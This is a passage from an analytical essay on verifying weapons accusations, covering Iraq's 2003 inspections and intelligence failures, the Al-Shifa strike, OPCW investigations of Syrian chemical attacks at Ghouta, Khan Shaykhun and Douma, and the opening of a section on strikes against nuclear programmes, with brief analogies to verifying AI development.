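Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed because the Security Council had already found that it had owned banned weapons and lied about them. This was reasonable in principle, since a state that says it has destroyed its weapons should be able to show evidence. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, reminded the Council that South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then gave them up, had won the world's confidence through two years of full cooperation with IAEA inspectors. But Iraq had poured much of its chemical and biological material into the ground,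 and Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure the amount.

One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion" that the agent existed, though he did not rule that out. He said Iraq should hand it over if it existed, and otherwise produce credible evidence that it did not.

American leaders treated the missing records as evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, Bush listed quantities of anthrax, botulinum toxin and nerve agent that Iraq could have produced, and said Saddam Hussein had given no evidence of destroying them. A week later, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that by a "conservative estimate" Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons agent.

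An unexplained gap in the records breached Iraq's duty to account for its weapons, but it was weak evidence that Iraq still had them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state hiding weapons would fail to account for them 95 per cent of the time, and a state that had secretly destroyed them without keeping good records would fail 90 per cent of the time. The failure would then multiply the odds of hidden weapons by 95/90, or about 1.06, which would raise an observer's estimate from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent.

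### Four claims and the evidence against them

UNMOVIC and the IAEA resumed inspections on 27 November 2002. By mid-February UNMOVIC had made more than 400 visits to more than 300 sites, all without notice, and Iraq had almost always let the inspectors in promptly. By 7 March the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites. The two bodies examined the main allegations, and the Iraq Survey Group could later recheck them with the country under occupation and Iraqi officials in custody.

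| American or British claim | What inspectors reported by 7 March 2003 | What the Iraq Survey Group found in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq sought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium | The tubes were probably for rockets | Rockets were the best explanation |
| Iraq sought uranium from Africa | The documents about Niger were not authentic | No evidence that Iraq sought foreign uranium after 1991 |
| Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories | No evidence of them | No evidence of them; two suspicious trailers made hydrogen |
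| Iraq had large chemical stockpiles | A few empty munitions, but large gaps in the records | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 |

The tubes show how an ambiguous purchase came to be treated as evidence of a nuclear programme. They were made of high-strength aluminium, to very precise dimensions that Iraq had specified. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, partly on the grounds that nobody would need such precision for a cheap rocket. Specialists in the US Department of Energy thought the tubes better suited to rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

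The IAEA found a more ordinary explanation for the tubes' specifications in Iraq's design papers, purchase records and committee minutes. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that engineers had copied the original measurements from a few imported rockets before 1987. The copies worked badly, and successive committees changed the specifications to try to save the project. ElBaradei added that Iraq probably could not have redesigned the tubes for centrifuges anyway.

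ElBaradei's team compared the supposed documents of a uranium sale by Niger with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the form, contents and signatures did not match. The IAEA concluded that the Niger allegations were unfounded, but promised to follow up any further evidence. Britain said it had other intelligence about African uranium, but did not give it to the inspectors.

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German officials questioned him and passed on his reports, but would not let American analysts interview him. Powell nevertheless described the laboratories to the Security Council in detail. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, said that his teams had found mobile food-testing laboratories and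 containers of seed-processing equipment, but no banned activity. The Iraq Survey Group later had "severe doubts" about Curveball's credibility, and in 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

Powell also showed satellite pictures of a munitions depot and said trucks there were for chemical decontamination. Blix replied in February that analysts had compared images taken several weeks apart, and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. The Iraq Survey Group later examined eleven depots with suspected links to chemical weapons. It found no chemical weapons activity at the one analysts had thought most suspicious.

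Iraq did breach its disarmament obligations, though not in the ways the United States and Britain had alleged. The inspectors found that it had illegally imported 380 missile engines and that its Al Samoud 2 missile could exceed the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq accepted an order to destroy the missiles and had scrapped 34 by 7 March. The Iraq Survey Group also found secret intelligence laboratories and designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres.

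### Why Saddam Hussein did not clear things up

Saddam Hussein had good reason to prove that he had disarmed, but he did not do so convincingly. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted sanctions lifted and intended to rebuild some of his weapons afterwards. He feared Iran most of all. He believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and he did not want Iran to know he had none left. According to the Acronym Institute, Duelfer, who led the group when it reported, said Saddam was deliberately ambiguous to deter Iran. Even many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether the country had such weapons, according to RFE/RL.

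The evidence about Saddam's intentions is weaker than the evidence about the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found no written plan to restart the programmes. It relied heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution and often tried to blame others. Saddam also let inspectors in in November 2002, which fits poorly with the idea that he was bluffing about having weapons. Duelfer called that decision a "key indicator" that Saddam had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004).

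Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, stresses that even if Iraq had not been bluffing, admitting more about its past weapons would have made other governments less willing to lift sanctions, while continuing to deny them would also have kept sanctions in place. She adds that Iraq's leaders struggled to control their own subordinates. The biological programme fits this account. Staff there hid details of how they had moved and destroyed bulk agent in 1991, so until the war Iraq kept giving the UN false information about weapons it no longer had. The people involved confessed only months after the war.

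### What the official inquiries found

The inquiries in both countries agreed that the intelligence was badly wrong. In July 2004 the US Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the agencies' main judgments in October 2002 either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. Analysts had built new estimates on old ones without passing on the uncertainty. They already assumed Iraq had a weapons programme, so they tended to read ambiguous evidence as proof of one. In 2005 a presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments on Iraq's weapons. It criticised them especially for relying on Curveball without checking him properly.

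The two inquiries found less evidence of political pressure. The Senate committee reported that officials had not coerced analysts into changing their judgments, although three Democratic members described an atmosphere of intense pressure in a separate statement. Robb and Silberman's commission agreed that no analyst had changed a finding for political reasons, but added that analysts worked in conditions that discouraged scepticism. Neither inquiry settled whether leaders had misused the intelligence, because the commission had no authority to examine that question and the Senate committee postponed it.

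A 2004 British review under Lord Butler, a retired civil servant unrelated to UNSCOM's Richard Butler, examined the dossier the government had published in September 2002. It found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence and left out warnings about how thin some of it was. The dossier claimed that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that the underlying intelligence report concerned battlefield munitions. The review judged the claim that Iraq had sought African uranium to be well-founded on the intelligence available at the time.

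The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2006) compared the agencies' prewar assessments with the evidence found in Iraq and concluded that Saddam Hussein had distrusted al-Qaeda and refused to help it. In 2008, the committee found that most of the administration's statements about weapons had matched what the agencies believed, although leaders had often hidden disagreements among the agencies. It was more critical of the statements about terrorism, finding that the intelligence contradicted Bush and Cheney's suggestions that Saddam was ready to give weapons to terrorists.

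The British Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, took seven years and reported in 2016. It concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful ways to disarm Iraq, and that Prime Minister Tony Blair had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It found no evidence that his office had improperly influenced the government's dossier on Iraqi weapons. It also published a note, beginning "I will be with you, whatever", that Blair sent President Bush in July 2002, eight months before the war.

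### Mistake or pretext

There is strong evidence that the leaders believed Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also suspected that it did. American commanders sent their troops into Iraq in protective suits, and the government then assigned a large team to search for weapons, which would have made little sense if it had expected to find none. But leaders can sincerely believe a claim and still use it as a pretext, so the four tests of conduct still apply.

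The accusers did not narrow their charges when inspectors contradicted them. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that he had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Nine days later, Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. He had some grounds for distrust, because the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, but he identified no mistake in the agency's work on the tubes or the documents. After the invasion, Washington shifted its emphasis from weapons to democracy, though Bush had made both arguments beforehand.

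The United States did not apply the same standard to other countries. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the nuclear nonproliferation treaty the next month, and Washington chose diplomacy. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and some of its nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Bush lifted the sanctions imposed over those tests in September 2001 because he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A government sincerely concerned about weapons could still have treated these countries differently, because only Iraq had a ceasefire that required it to disarm, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response to an attack. But if the United States chose Iraq because it was weak, that is hard to reconcile with the claim that Iraq was uniquely dangerous.

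The United States had a mixed record on inspections. It voted for Resolution 1441, sent intelligence to the inspectors and lent them a U-2 surveillance aircraft. But it went to war while both inspectorates were asking for more time. ElBaradei had said in January that a few more months would be "a valuable investment in peace" (UN News, 2003).

The US response went well beyond the alleged breach. On 17 March Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the White House said troops would enter to look for weapons even if the three men left. Iraq could not have met that ultimatum by handing over weapons. The administration argued that only a new government could be trusted to stay disarmed. This argument concerned who controlled any weapons programmes, and it would have applied even if inspectors had confirmed there were none.

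Joseph Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023) describes how historians still disagree about motive. Scholars such as Melvyn Leffler, who relied on interviews with Bush's officials, think the main cause was fear of another attack after 11 September. Others, such as Ahsan Butt, think the administration wanted to demonstrate American power and used the weapons as a pretext. Only the first view explains why the United States invaded in 2003 and not in 1998, and only the second explains why it invaded Iraq and not North Korea.

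Scholars also disagree about whether the diplomacy of late 2002 was sincere. Leffler argues that Bush was undecided until January 2003 and was honestly testing whether Iraq would disarm. Michael Mazarr argues that the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001. Stieb agrees, and adds that Washington set the standard for successful inspections so high that failure was almost certain. British minutes from July 2002 support this view. In them, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, just back from Washington, reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". This was a second-hand impression, and the phrase leaves unclear which facts officials were shaping.

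Tenet, the CIA director, wrote in his memoir that he doubted the weapons were the main cause of the war, and called them "the public face" of it. He had an interest in shifting blame from his agency to the politicians, but his account fits the administration's conduct better than the idea that it simply made a mistake about the weapons. Its leaders probably did believe that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but they probably would have wanted Saddam Hussein gone anyway. It is much less certain that they could have gone to war without accusing him of having such weapons. Congress might have refused to authorise the war, and the British government's legal case depended entirely on Iraq's failure to disarm.

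### Why working inspections did not stop the war

By March 2003 inspectors had access to the whole country, had refuted the best-known nuclear claims and were destroying missiles. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that verifying the remaining disarmament would "not take years, nor weeks, but months".

He also acknowledged that Iraq's cooperation on access might owe much to "strong outside pressure". That pressure came largely from the American and British troops assembling around Iraq. Commanders could not keep an invasion force waiting in the desert indefinitely, and they did not want to fight in summer heat wearing chemical protection suits. The deployment that had helped inspectors gain access therefore also left them less time than they needed. Withdrawing the troops would have removed the time limit, but Iraq might then have started obstructing inspectors again.

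Inspectors and Iraq's accusers were also trying to answer different questions. Blix could count missiles and test samples, but the United Nations summary of the 7 March debate shows that some Council members wanted to know whether Iraq had made a "strategic decision" to disarm. No inspection could establish what Saddam Hussein had decided. Blix reported that Iraq's cooperation had become "active" or even "proactive" since January, but that help arriving three or four months late could not count as immediate. Both supporters and opponents of war could quote parts of that assessment.

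Washington gave little weight to inspectors' failure to find weapons. If inspectors had even a one-in-two chance of finding any weapons Iraq had, then finding none should have lowered a 50 per cent estimate that Iraq had them to 33 per cent. But American analysts expected Iraq to hide its weapons well, so they thought an Iraq with weapons would pass inspections almost as often as one without them. They took discoveries such as the Al Samoud missiles as confirmation that Iraq was cheating, so almost no inspection result could have counted in Iraq's favour.

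Finally, nobody could make the United States wait. On 7 March Britain, with American and Spanish support, proposed giving Iraq until 17 March to hand over its banned weapons and "all information regarding prior destruction" (draft quoted by the Iraq Inquiry). Iraq had been saying for years that it did not have all that information. France threatened to veto the resolution, most of the Council opposed it, and its sponsors abandoned it on 17 March. The UN withdrew its inspectors the next day. On 19 March Blix gave the Council the list of remaining disarmament tasks it had requested. The invasion began that night. Blix (2003) recalled a month later, in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, that the Council took no decision on the list.

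## Chemical weapons and the dispute over who was responsible

The dispute over Iraq was about what a government possessed. When someone is accused of releasing a gas, or of releasing an AI system into a foreign network, observers have to settle whether it happened, who did it, and who has the authority to make those findings. Answering one question can leave the others open. Finding sarin in a victim's blood, for example, does not establish who fired the rocket.

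### One soil sample from Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The Clinton administration said that the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and was helping to make the nerve agent VX. Its physical evidence was one soil sample that a CIA operative had collected near the plant. Officials said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. CBS News reported that EMPTA had no other known use and quoted a weapons expert who vouched for the reliability of soil samples.

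But the sample was weak evidence against the factory. A spokesman for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, said that EMPTA had legitimate uses in limited quantities, such as killing fungus, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a left-wing outlet that opposed the strike. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that the CIA had supposedly collected the soil two months before the attack and analysed it a month later. Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that the sample could show only that EMPTA had been present months earlier, whereas a lawful target must serve a military purpose at the time of the attack. The soil also came from outside the plant, so somebody could have spilled or stored the chemical there even if the factory made none.

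The factory's owner, Salah Idris, hired Thomas Tullius, who chaired Boston University's chemistry department, to oversee tests of the ruins. Samples from 13 places, including a septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole site, contained neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999). Idris stood to benefit from that result, but several leading laboratories did the testing.

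Sudan asked the UN Security Council to investigate. The United States rejected the request and also refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil, as Human Rights Watch later complained. Protecting a spy was a poor reason for refusing the tests, since a laboratory could have tested any remaining soil without learning who had dug it up. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so no government could demand one of the short-notice "challenge inspections" that the treaty allows. In December 1998 Sudan resorted to circulating a study by an American scholar, Michael Barletta, who concluded that the factory had probably played no part in chemical weapons. The United Nations' *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998) reproduces the study.

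Some later evidence supports the accusers. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al-Qaeda, testified in an American court about the group's activities in Sudan. The New York Review of Books called his testimony "partial, but nonetheless striking" support for the claim that al-Qaeda was involved in producing chemical weapons in Khartoum. But evidence of production in the city does not show that this factory was involved.

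The strike came three days after Clinton admitted an affair with Monica Lewinsky, and critics said the factory was a pretext for distracting the public from the scandal. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2001 attacks, found no reason to doubt the aides who said they had considered only national security. An honest mistake is therefore the more likely explanation, even though the government refused to let anyone check its work. The commission also thought that doubts about the Al-Shifa evidence had probably contributed to later reluctance to use force against bin Laden.

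### Ghouta, where the UN could not name the attacker

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. UN investigators were already in the capital to look into earlier allegations. Their mandate was to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. On 16 September they reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets containing sarin had been used.

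The report still included the compass bearings of two rockets' flight paths, and outside analysts extended those lines back to a Syrian military base. Other analysts calculated that the larger type of rocket flew only about two kilometres, too short a distance to have come from that base. Russia blamed the rebels. In 2014 a separate UN human rights inquiry found that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile, but it did not formally name a culprit.

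The United States and Britain had prepared to strike before the investigators reported. The British prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and on 29 August he lost a vote in Parliament. President Barack Obama then turned to Congress, and while it debated, Russia and the United States agreed a plan under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW confirmed their destruction, but it later emerged that Syria had kept weapons back. Even so, Washington's threat of force, though never carried out, led to the removal of far more chemicals than later bombing raids did.

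### Two investigating bodies and the Russian vetoes

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to examine reports of chlorine attacks in Syria. Like the investigators at Ghouta, it could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but could not assign blame. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible in cases the mission had confirmed. By the end of 2016 it had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State, a jihadist group fighting both the government and other rebels, for one mustard agent attack. Because it had found against both sides, it was hard to accuse the mechanism of partisanship.

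The hardest case was Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town where sarin killed more than 80 people on 4 April 2017. Three days later, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Syrian airbase it said the attack had come from. The Fact-Finding Mission confirmed the use of sarin in June, and in October the Joint Investigative Mechanism held Syria responsible. The Mechanism relied partly on the shape of the crater, which suggested a bomb from an aircraft, and partly on impurities in the sarin, which matched those in a precursor from Syria's stockpile.

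Neither body had visited the town, and Russia reasonably asked why. Hospital records also showed 57 patients arriving before the attack, and the investigators said they could not tell whether the cause was staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos. But mistaken admission times would not change the chemistry of the sarin, so the discrepancy weakens the case much less than it would if the case had rested on the hospital's evidence.

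On 24 October 2017, two days before the Joint Investigative Mechanism's report on the Khan Shaykhun attack reached the Security Council, Russia vetoed an extension of the Mechanism's mandate. It vetoed extensions twice more in November, and the body closed. That left no international institution with the power to determine who had carried out a chemical attack in Syria.

### Striking before the finding at Douma

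On the evening of 7 April 2018, during an offensive to retake Douma, the last rebel-held town in Ghouta, two gas cylinders hit two apartment buildings. According to OPCW (2023), the organisation's report on the attack, one of the cylinders killed 43 people. The rebels negotiated their surrender the next morning, so the attack had an evident military purpose. Three days after the attack, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new body to assign blame.

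The first fact-finders set out on 12 April, according to a leaked draft of their interim report, OPCW (2020). In the early hours of 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, and a military site near Homs. The fact-finders did not reach the first building in Douma until 21 April.

| Attack | Armed response | Independent finding that somebody used a chemical weapon | Independent finding of who did it |
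|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 21 August 2013 | Threatened, then dropped | September 2013 | None by a body with power to assign blame |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | 7 April 2017 | June 2017 | October 2017 |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | 14 April 2018 | March 2019 | January 2023 |

The three governments had a serious argument for not waiting. Because of the Russian vetoes, the fact-finders had no mandate to say who was responsible, and an answer took almost five years. Russian military police also controlled the site, and both Russia and Syria had reason to hide what had happened there. The strikes hit places that the three governments linked to chemical weapons and did not aim to overthrow President Bashar al-Assad. In that respect they look much less like a pretext than the invasion of Iraq.

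Even so, the accusers got part of the charge wrong. American officials said they had significant information pointing to sarin as well as chlorine, but the OPCW's first tests found possible chlorine and no nerve agent, as Al-Bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma* (2018) reported, and the OPCW never found any. The choice of Barzah was also questionable, because OPCW inspectors had visited the centre in November 2017 and seen no breach of the Convention. They could have missed something, but the three governments published no evidence that they had.

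The strike also damaged the credibility of the investigation that followed it. A finding that no chemical attack took place would have meant that three of the OPCW's most powerful members had bombed a country by mistake. Critics could therefore say that the organisation had reached the conclusion those members needed. The strike does not show that this happened, but accusers who wait for the findings before acting avoid this criticism.

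### The vote to let inspectors assign blame

Britain and its allies moved attribution out of the Security Council, where Russia could block it. On 27 June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The staff formed the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019.

Russia said that the vote exceeded the members' powers under the treaty, and Syria refused to recognise it. The objection has some substance, since the Convention does not expressly authorise the staff to name perpetrators. The majority relied on a clause that lets the members oversee how the treaty works and review compliance. But a 2013 Security Council resolution that Russia had voted for already required Syria to give OPCW personnel access to any site or person they thought important. Syria nevertheless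 refused a visa to the new team's coordinator in April 2019, according to the OPCW's *Remarks of the Director-General at the Briefing for States Parties* (2019).

The team has less authority than the dispute suggests. It establishes facts on "reasonable grounds", a standard common in international inquiries and lower than proof in a criminal trial. It cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the treaty. Its coordinator stressed that the consequences were for the members' governing bodies and the courts to decide (OPCW, 2023). The arrangement does not authorise any member to use force based on a report.

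### How investigators traced the gas and the cylinders

Chlorine gas reacts with its surroundings and disappears within hours, so the fact-finders, who arrived after two weeks, looked for chemicals it leaves behind. Concrete contains traces of organic compounds called phenols, and chlorine attaches to them one atom at a time. Household bleach can also do this, so someone could have splashed it around to fake an attack. However, each added atom makes the next harder to attach. According to the OPCW report, bleach can add three, but the fourth requires chlorine gas. Analysts found phenols with four chlorine atoms in concrete from the room directly under one cylinder. A control sample taken 20 metres from the building's entrance had no reportable level of any chlorinated phenols, which makes general pollution an unlikely explanation.

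On 8 April, before any inspector arrived, someone outside the OPCW collected the sample that distinguished gas from bleach. Its value as evidence therefore depends on the chain of custody, the record of who held it at every moment, which shows whether anyone could have tampered with it. The team said it had reconstructed the chain up to 24 July 2018, when an approved laboratory received the concrete. The inspectors' own sample from the edge of the crater contained the three-atom version, which fits either gas or bleach.

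Other evidence did not depend on that piece of concrete. Two groups independently modelled how gas spread through the building. Chlorine is about 2.5 times as heavy as air, and in both models it sank through the hole in the roof to the floors below, with the highest concentration under the cylinder. Dried droplets on the cylinder's body were consistent with condensation, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and chills the metal.

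A ballistics expert worked out how fast each cylinder had been moving when it hit. Without air resistance, an object that falls from a height of h metres lands at a speed of

v = √(2 × 9.81 × h) metres per second

The cylinder at the second building had to be moving at least 50 metres per second to break through the roof. The tallest neighbouring building stood about 16 metres above that roof, so a cylinder pushed off it would have landed at only 18 metres per second, too slow to make the hole. A cylinder falling 175 metres would reach 59 metres per second without air resistance, close to the 55 in the team's simulations, which included air resistance. Each cylinder had a metal frame with tail fins, and wheels that would let a crew roll it out of an aircraft.

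The team used flight observations to identify the aircraft. Five Mi-8 or Mi-17 helicopters left Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23, and observers saw five over Douma between 19:10 and 19:38. The flight from Dumayr to Douma takes about eight minutes at full speed. No other airbase within range was active during that hour. Witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:40.

The last step, attributing the helicopters to the Syrian air force, is the weakest, because Russia flew the same types in Syria. The team relied on indirect evidence. It had credible information that Syria had assigned seven of these helicopters to an elite army unit at Dumayr, and it had earlier linked Syrian helicopters to similar cylinders in two other towns. It had no conclusive information that anyone else was operating the helicopters over Douma. This evidence is enough for reasonable grounds, but a criminal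 court might require more.

Syria's conduct limited what the team could add. Syria kept the team away from both sites and reported in July 2021 that an Israeli air strike had destroyed the two cylinders it had promised to store securely. The case of Iraq had shown that such obstruction does not prove guilt, and the team did not treat it as proof.

### The leaked engineering assessment

In May 2019 a group of British academics sceptical of the accusations against Assad published an internal document about the two cylinders, written by Ian Henderson, a South African engineer on the OPCW's staff. He judged that there was a "higher probability" that somebody had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. If he was right, rebels had probably staged the scene. The academics went much further than Henderson and declared the staging "beyond reasonable doubt", according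 to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), an article on Al-Bab, a website that has long argued against the sceptics.

Henderson argued that a cylinder falling on the first building would have gone right through the roof, whereas this one had stopped in the hole. His simulations assumed a drop from at least 500 metres. By the formula above, a 500-metre fall gives a speed of up to 99 metres per second and nearly three times the energy of a fall from 175 metres. The 2023 report replied, convincingly, that he had given no reason for the 500-metre minimum and that his results showed only that the cylinder had fallen from lower down.

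Henderson could not see how the cylinder at the second building had passed through the hole with its valve intact, or how it had then ended up on a bed on the other side of the room. The team measured the cylinder and its frame at 167.5 centimetres and the hole at 166, but estimated that the impact had shortened the frame to about 150, which answers the first point. On the second, its experts thought the cylinder could have hit the floor, turned over and bounced. They called this possible and plausible but did not reproduce it in a test, so the best explanation of the oddity Henderson found is still a reconstruction.

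According to Al-Bab's *OPCW replies to Russian and Syrian critiques of its Douma report* (2019), Russia also objected that the fact-finders' figures implied a drop from below 200 metres, where ground fire would have brought down any helicopter. Flying that low would have been dangerous, but the 2023 team put the drop height anywhere between about 140 metres and just under 1,000, and the attack took place after sunset during a heavy bombardment. It is harder to believe that rebels put the cylinders there by hand. They would have had to carry two assemblies weighing almost 300 kilograms each up several flights of stairs, under shelling and unnoticed, to roofs with holes of the right shape.

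The OPCW handled the dissent badly at first. Its director-general said that Henderson's paper pointed towards attribution, which was outside the fact-finders' mandate, and sent it to the new team. Yet the fact-finders had themselves discussed cylinders falling from above. Only the government's side had aircraft, as Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* explains, so the fact-finders could hardly conclude that the cylinders had fallen from the sky without also implying who was responsible. Three outside experts examined the impacts for the fact-finders, but the OPCW has never published their reports, so other engineers cannot compare them with Henderson's.

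The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which examined the leak, found that Henderson had played a minor supporting role and had not seen the witness interviews, laboratory results or outside experts' work. He had ignored an instruction not to contact third parties and had given university professors a drive containing highly protected files. The inquiry also found that Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped to draft the interim report, had disclosed confidential information after leaving. It could not establish that either man had sent the assessment to the website. The findings show what evidence Henderson lacked, but his breach of confidentiality does not show that his calculations were wrong.

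Whelan later won a case against the OPCW at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears disputes between international bodies and their staff. The tribunal ordered the OPCW to withdraw his punishment, and awarded him 20,000 euros because the organisation had not followed due process. Whelan (2026) presents this as justice after six years. The judges did not consider whether there had been a chemical attack, though his supporters say that the ruling vindicates his account of Douma. The ruling is still relevant to the OPCW's credibility, because outsiders who cannot see the evidence have to judge an inspectorate partly by how it treats its own dissenters.

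### Discrediting a finding to protect the guilty

Henderson and Whelan may well have been sincere. In a statement summarised by United Nations (2020), Henderson said that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" about whether a chemical attack had occurred, and that he held the OPCW in the highest regard. Leaked minutes show that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 thought the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine exposure. The later team answered this serious objection with a new toxicologist and the two gas models, which indicated very high concentrations inside the building where people died.

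Russia had vetoed the body that could assign blame, then challenged the legality of its replacement. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park beside its headquarters. The next day, according to Al-Bab, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. He said the samples contained traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent. Sputnik News, a Russian outlet, claimed that neither Russia nor the Soviet Union had ever made BZ. The OPCW explained that the BZ was in a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's accuracy.

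In January 2022, the attribution team asked Russia for any concrete information about Douma. Russia replied that the team had no legal basis and supplied no information. One practical way to tell an honest doubter from a government protecting an ally is to see whether the doubter names a test that would settle the matter and accepts the result. Russia instead objected to each investigation while helping to keep investigators from the evidence.

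The attribution team received reliable reports that people with knowledge of the Douma attack, including medical staff, had faced threats and coercion. Russia brought witnesses to The Hague in April 2018 to say that there had been no chemical attack. After Assad fell, several Douma medics told the news agency AFP that his security services had pressured them to deny the attack.

Secrecy made the campaign easier. The OPCW has to hide the names of witnesses whom the accused state might kill, but it also concealed technical reports that endangered nobody. Documents leaked one at a time, and readers had little official material to judge them against.

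### What has emerged since Assad fell

Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days, and Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, warned that such strikes could destroy evidence. Syria's new government, led by former rebels, invited the inspectors back.

The old government had declared 26 sites. The OPCW has since learned of more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme, and its teams had visited more than 20 of them by spring 2026, according to Al-Bab. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that it and the Syrian authorities had found a cache of undeclared chemical weapons (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). By September inspectors had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical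 stockpile purge*, 2026).

These discoveries prove that Assad's government lied to the OPCW about its arsenal. They make its denials of individual attacks less believable, but they do not show who attacked Douma, where the weapon was an industrial gas that Syria could lawfully own.

Documents could provide more direct evidence. Syria had given the OPCW about 100,000 of them by October, according to the Syrian state news agency report *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). Orders, flight logs or stock records from April 2018 could confirm or contradict the attribution team's account. Investigators will need to authenticate them carefully, because they come from a government whose leaders fought Assad and would gain from his conviction.

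OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after the team's first findings. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported that they restored those rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances". Punishing individuals has been harder. French judges issued a warrant for Assad's arrest over Ghouta in November 2023, but France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was a serving head of state when the judges issued it. The court left the judges free to seek a new warrant.

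## Strikes and sabotage against suspected nuclear programmes

Some governments have attacked weapons programmes before any weapon existed. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and a computer worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian plant. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which is made in reactors, or highly enriched uranium, which most states now make in centrifuges. Reactors and centrifuges also have civilian uses, so an accuser has to infer what their owner intends, as it would with a building full of AI chips.

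Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each also signs a safeguards agreement, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the state has declared all its nuclear material. Attacks on suspected nuclear programmes differ in how much IAEA inspectors knew beforehand and how much they could see afterwards.

| Attack | What inspectors knew beforehand | What happened to inspections |
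|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | They visited regularly and had found no breach | They continued, but missed Iraq's later secret programme |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Nothing | Syria allowed one visit, then refused more for years |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Iran was enriching uranium against Security Council orders | They continued |
| Iran, June 2025 | Iran had hidden past work, but they saw no sign of a current weapons programme | Iran kept them out of the bombed sites |
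| Iran, from February 2026 | They could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium | They stopped almost everywhere |

### Osirak, a reactor under inspection

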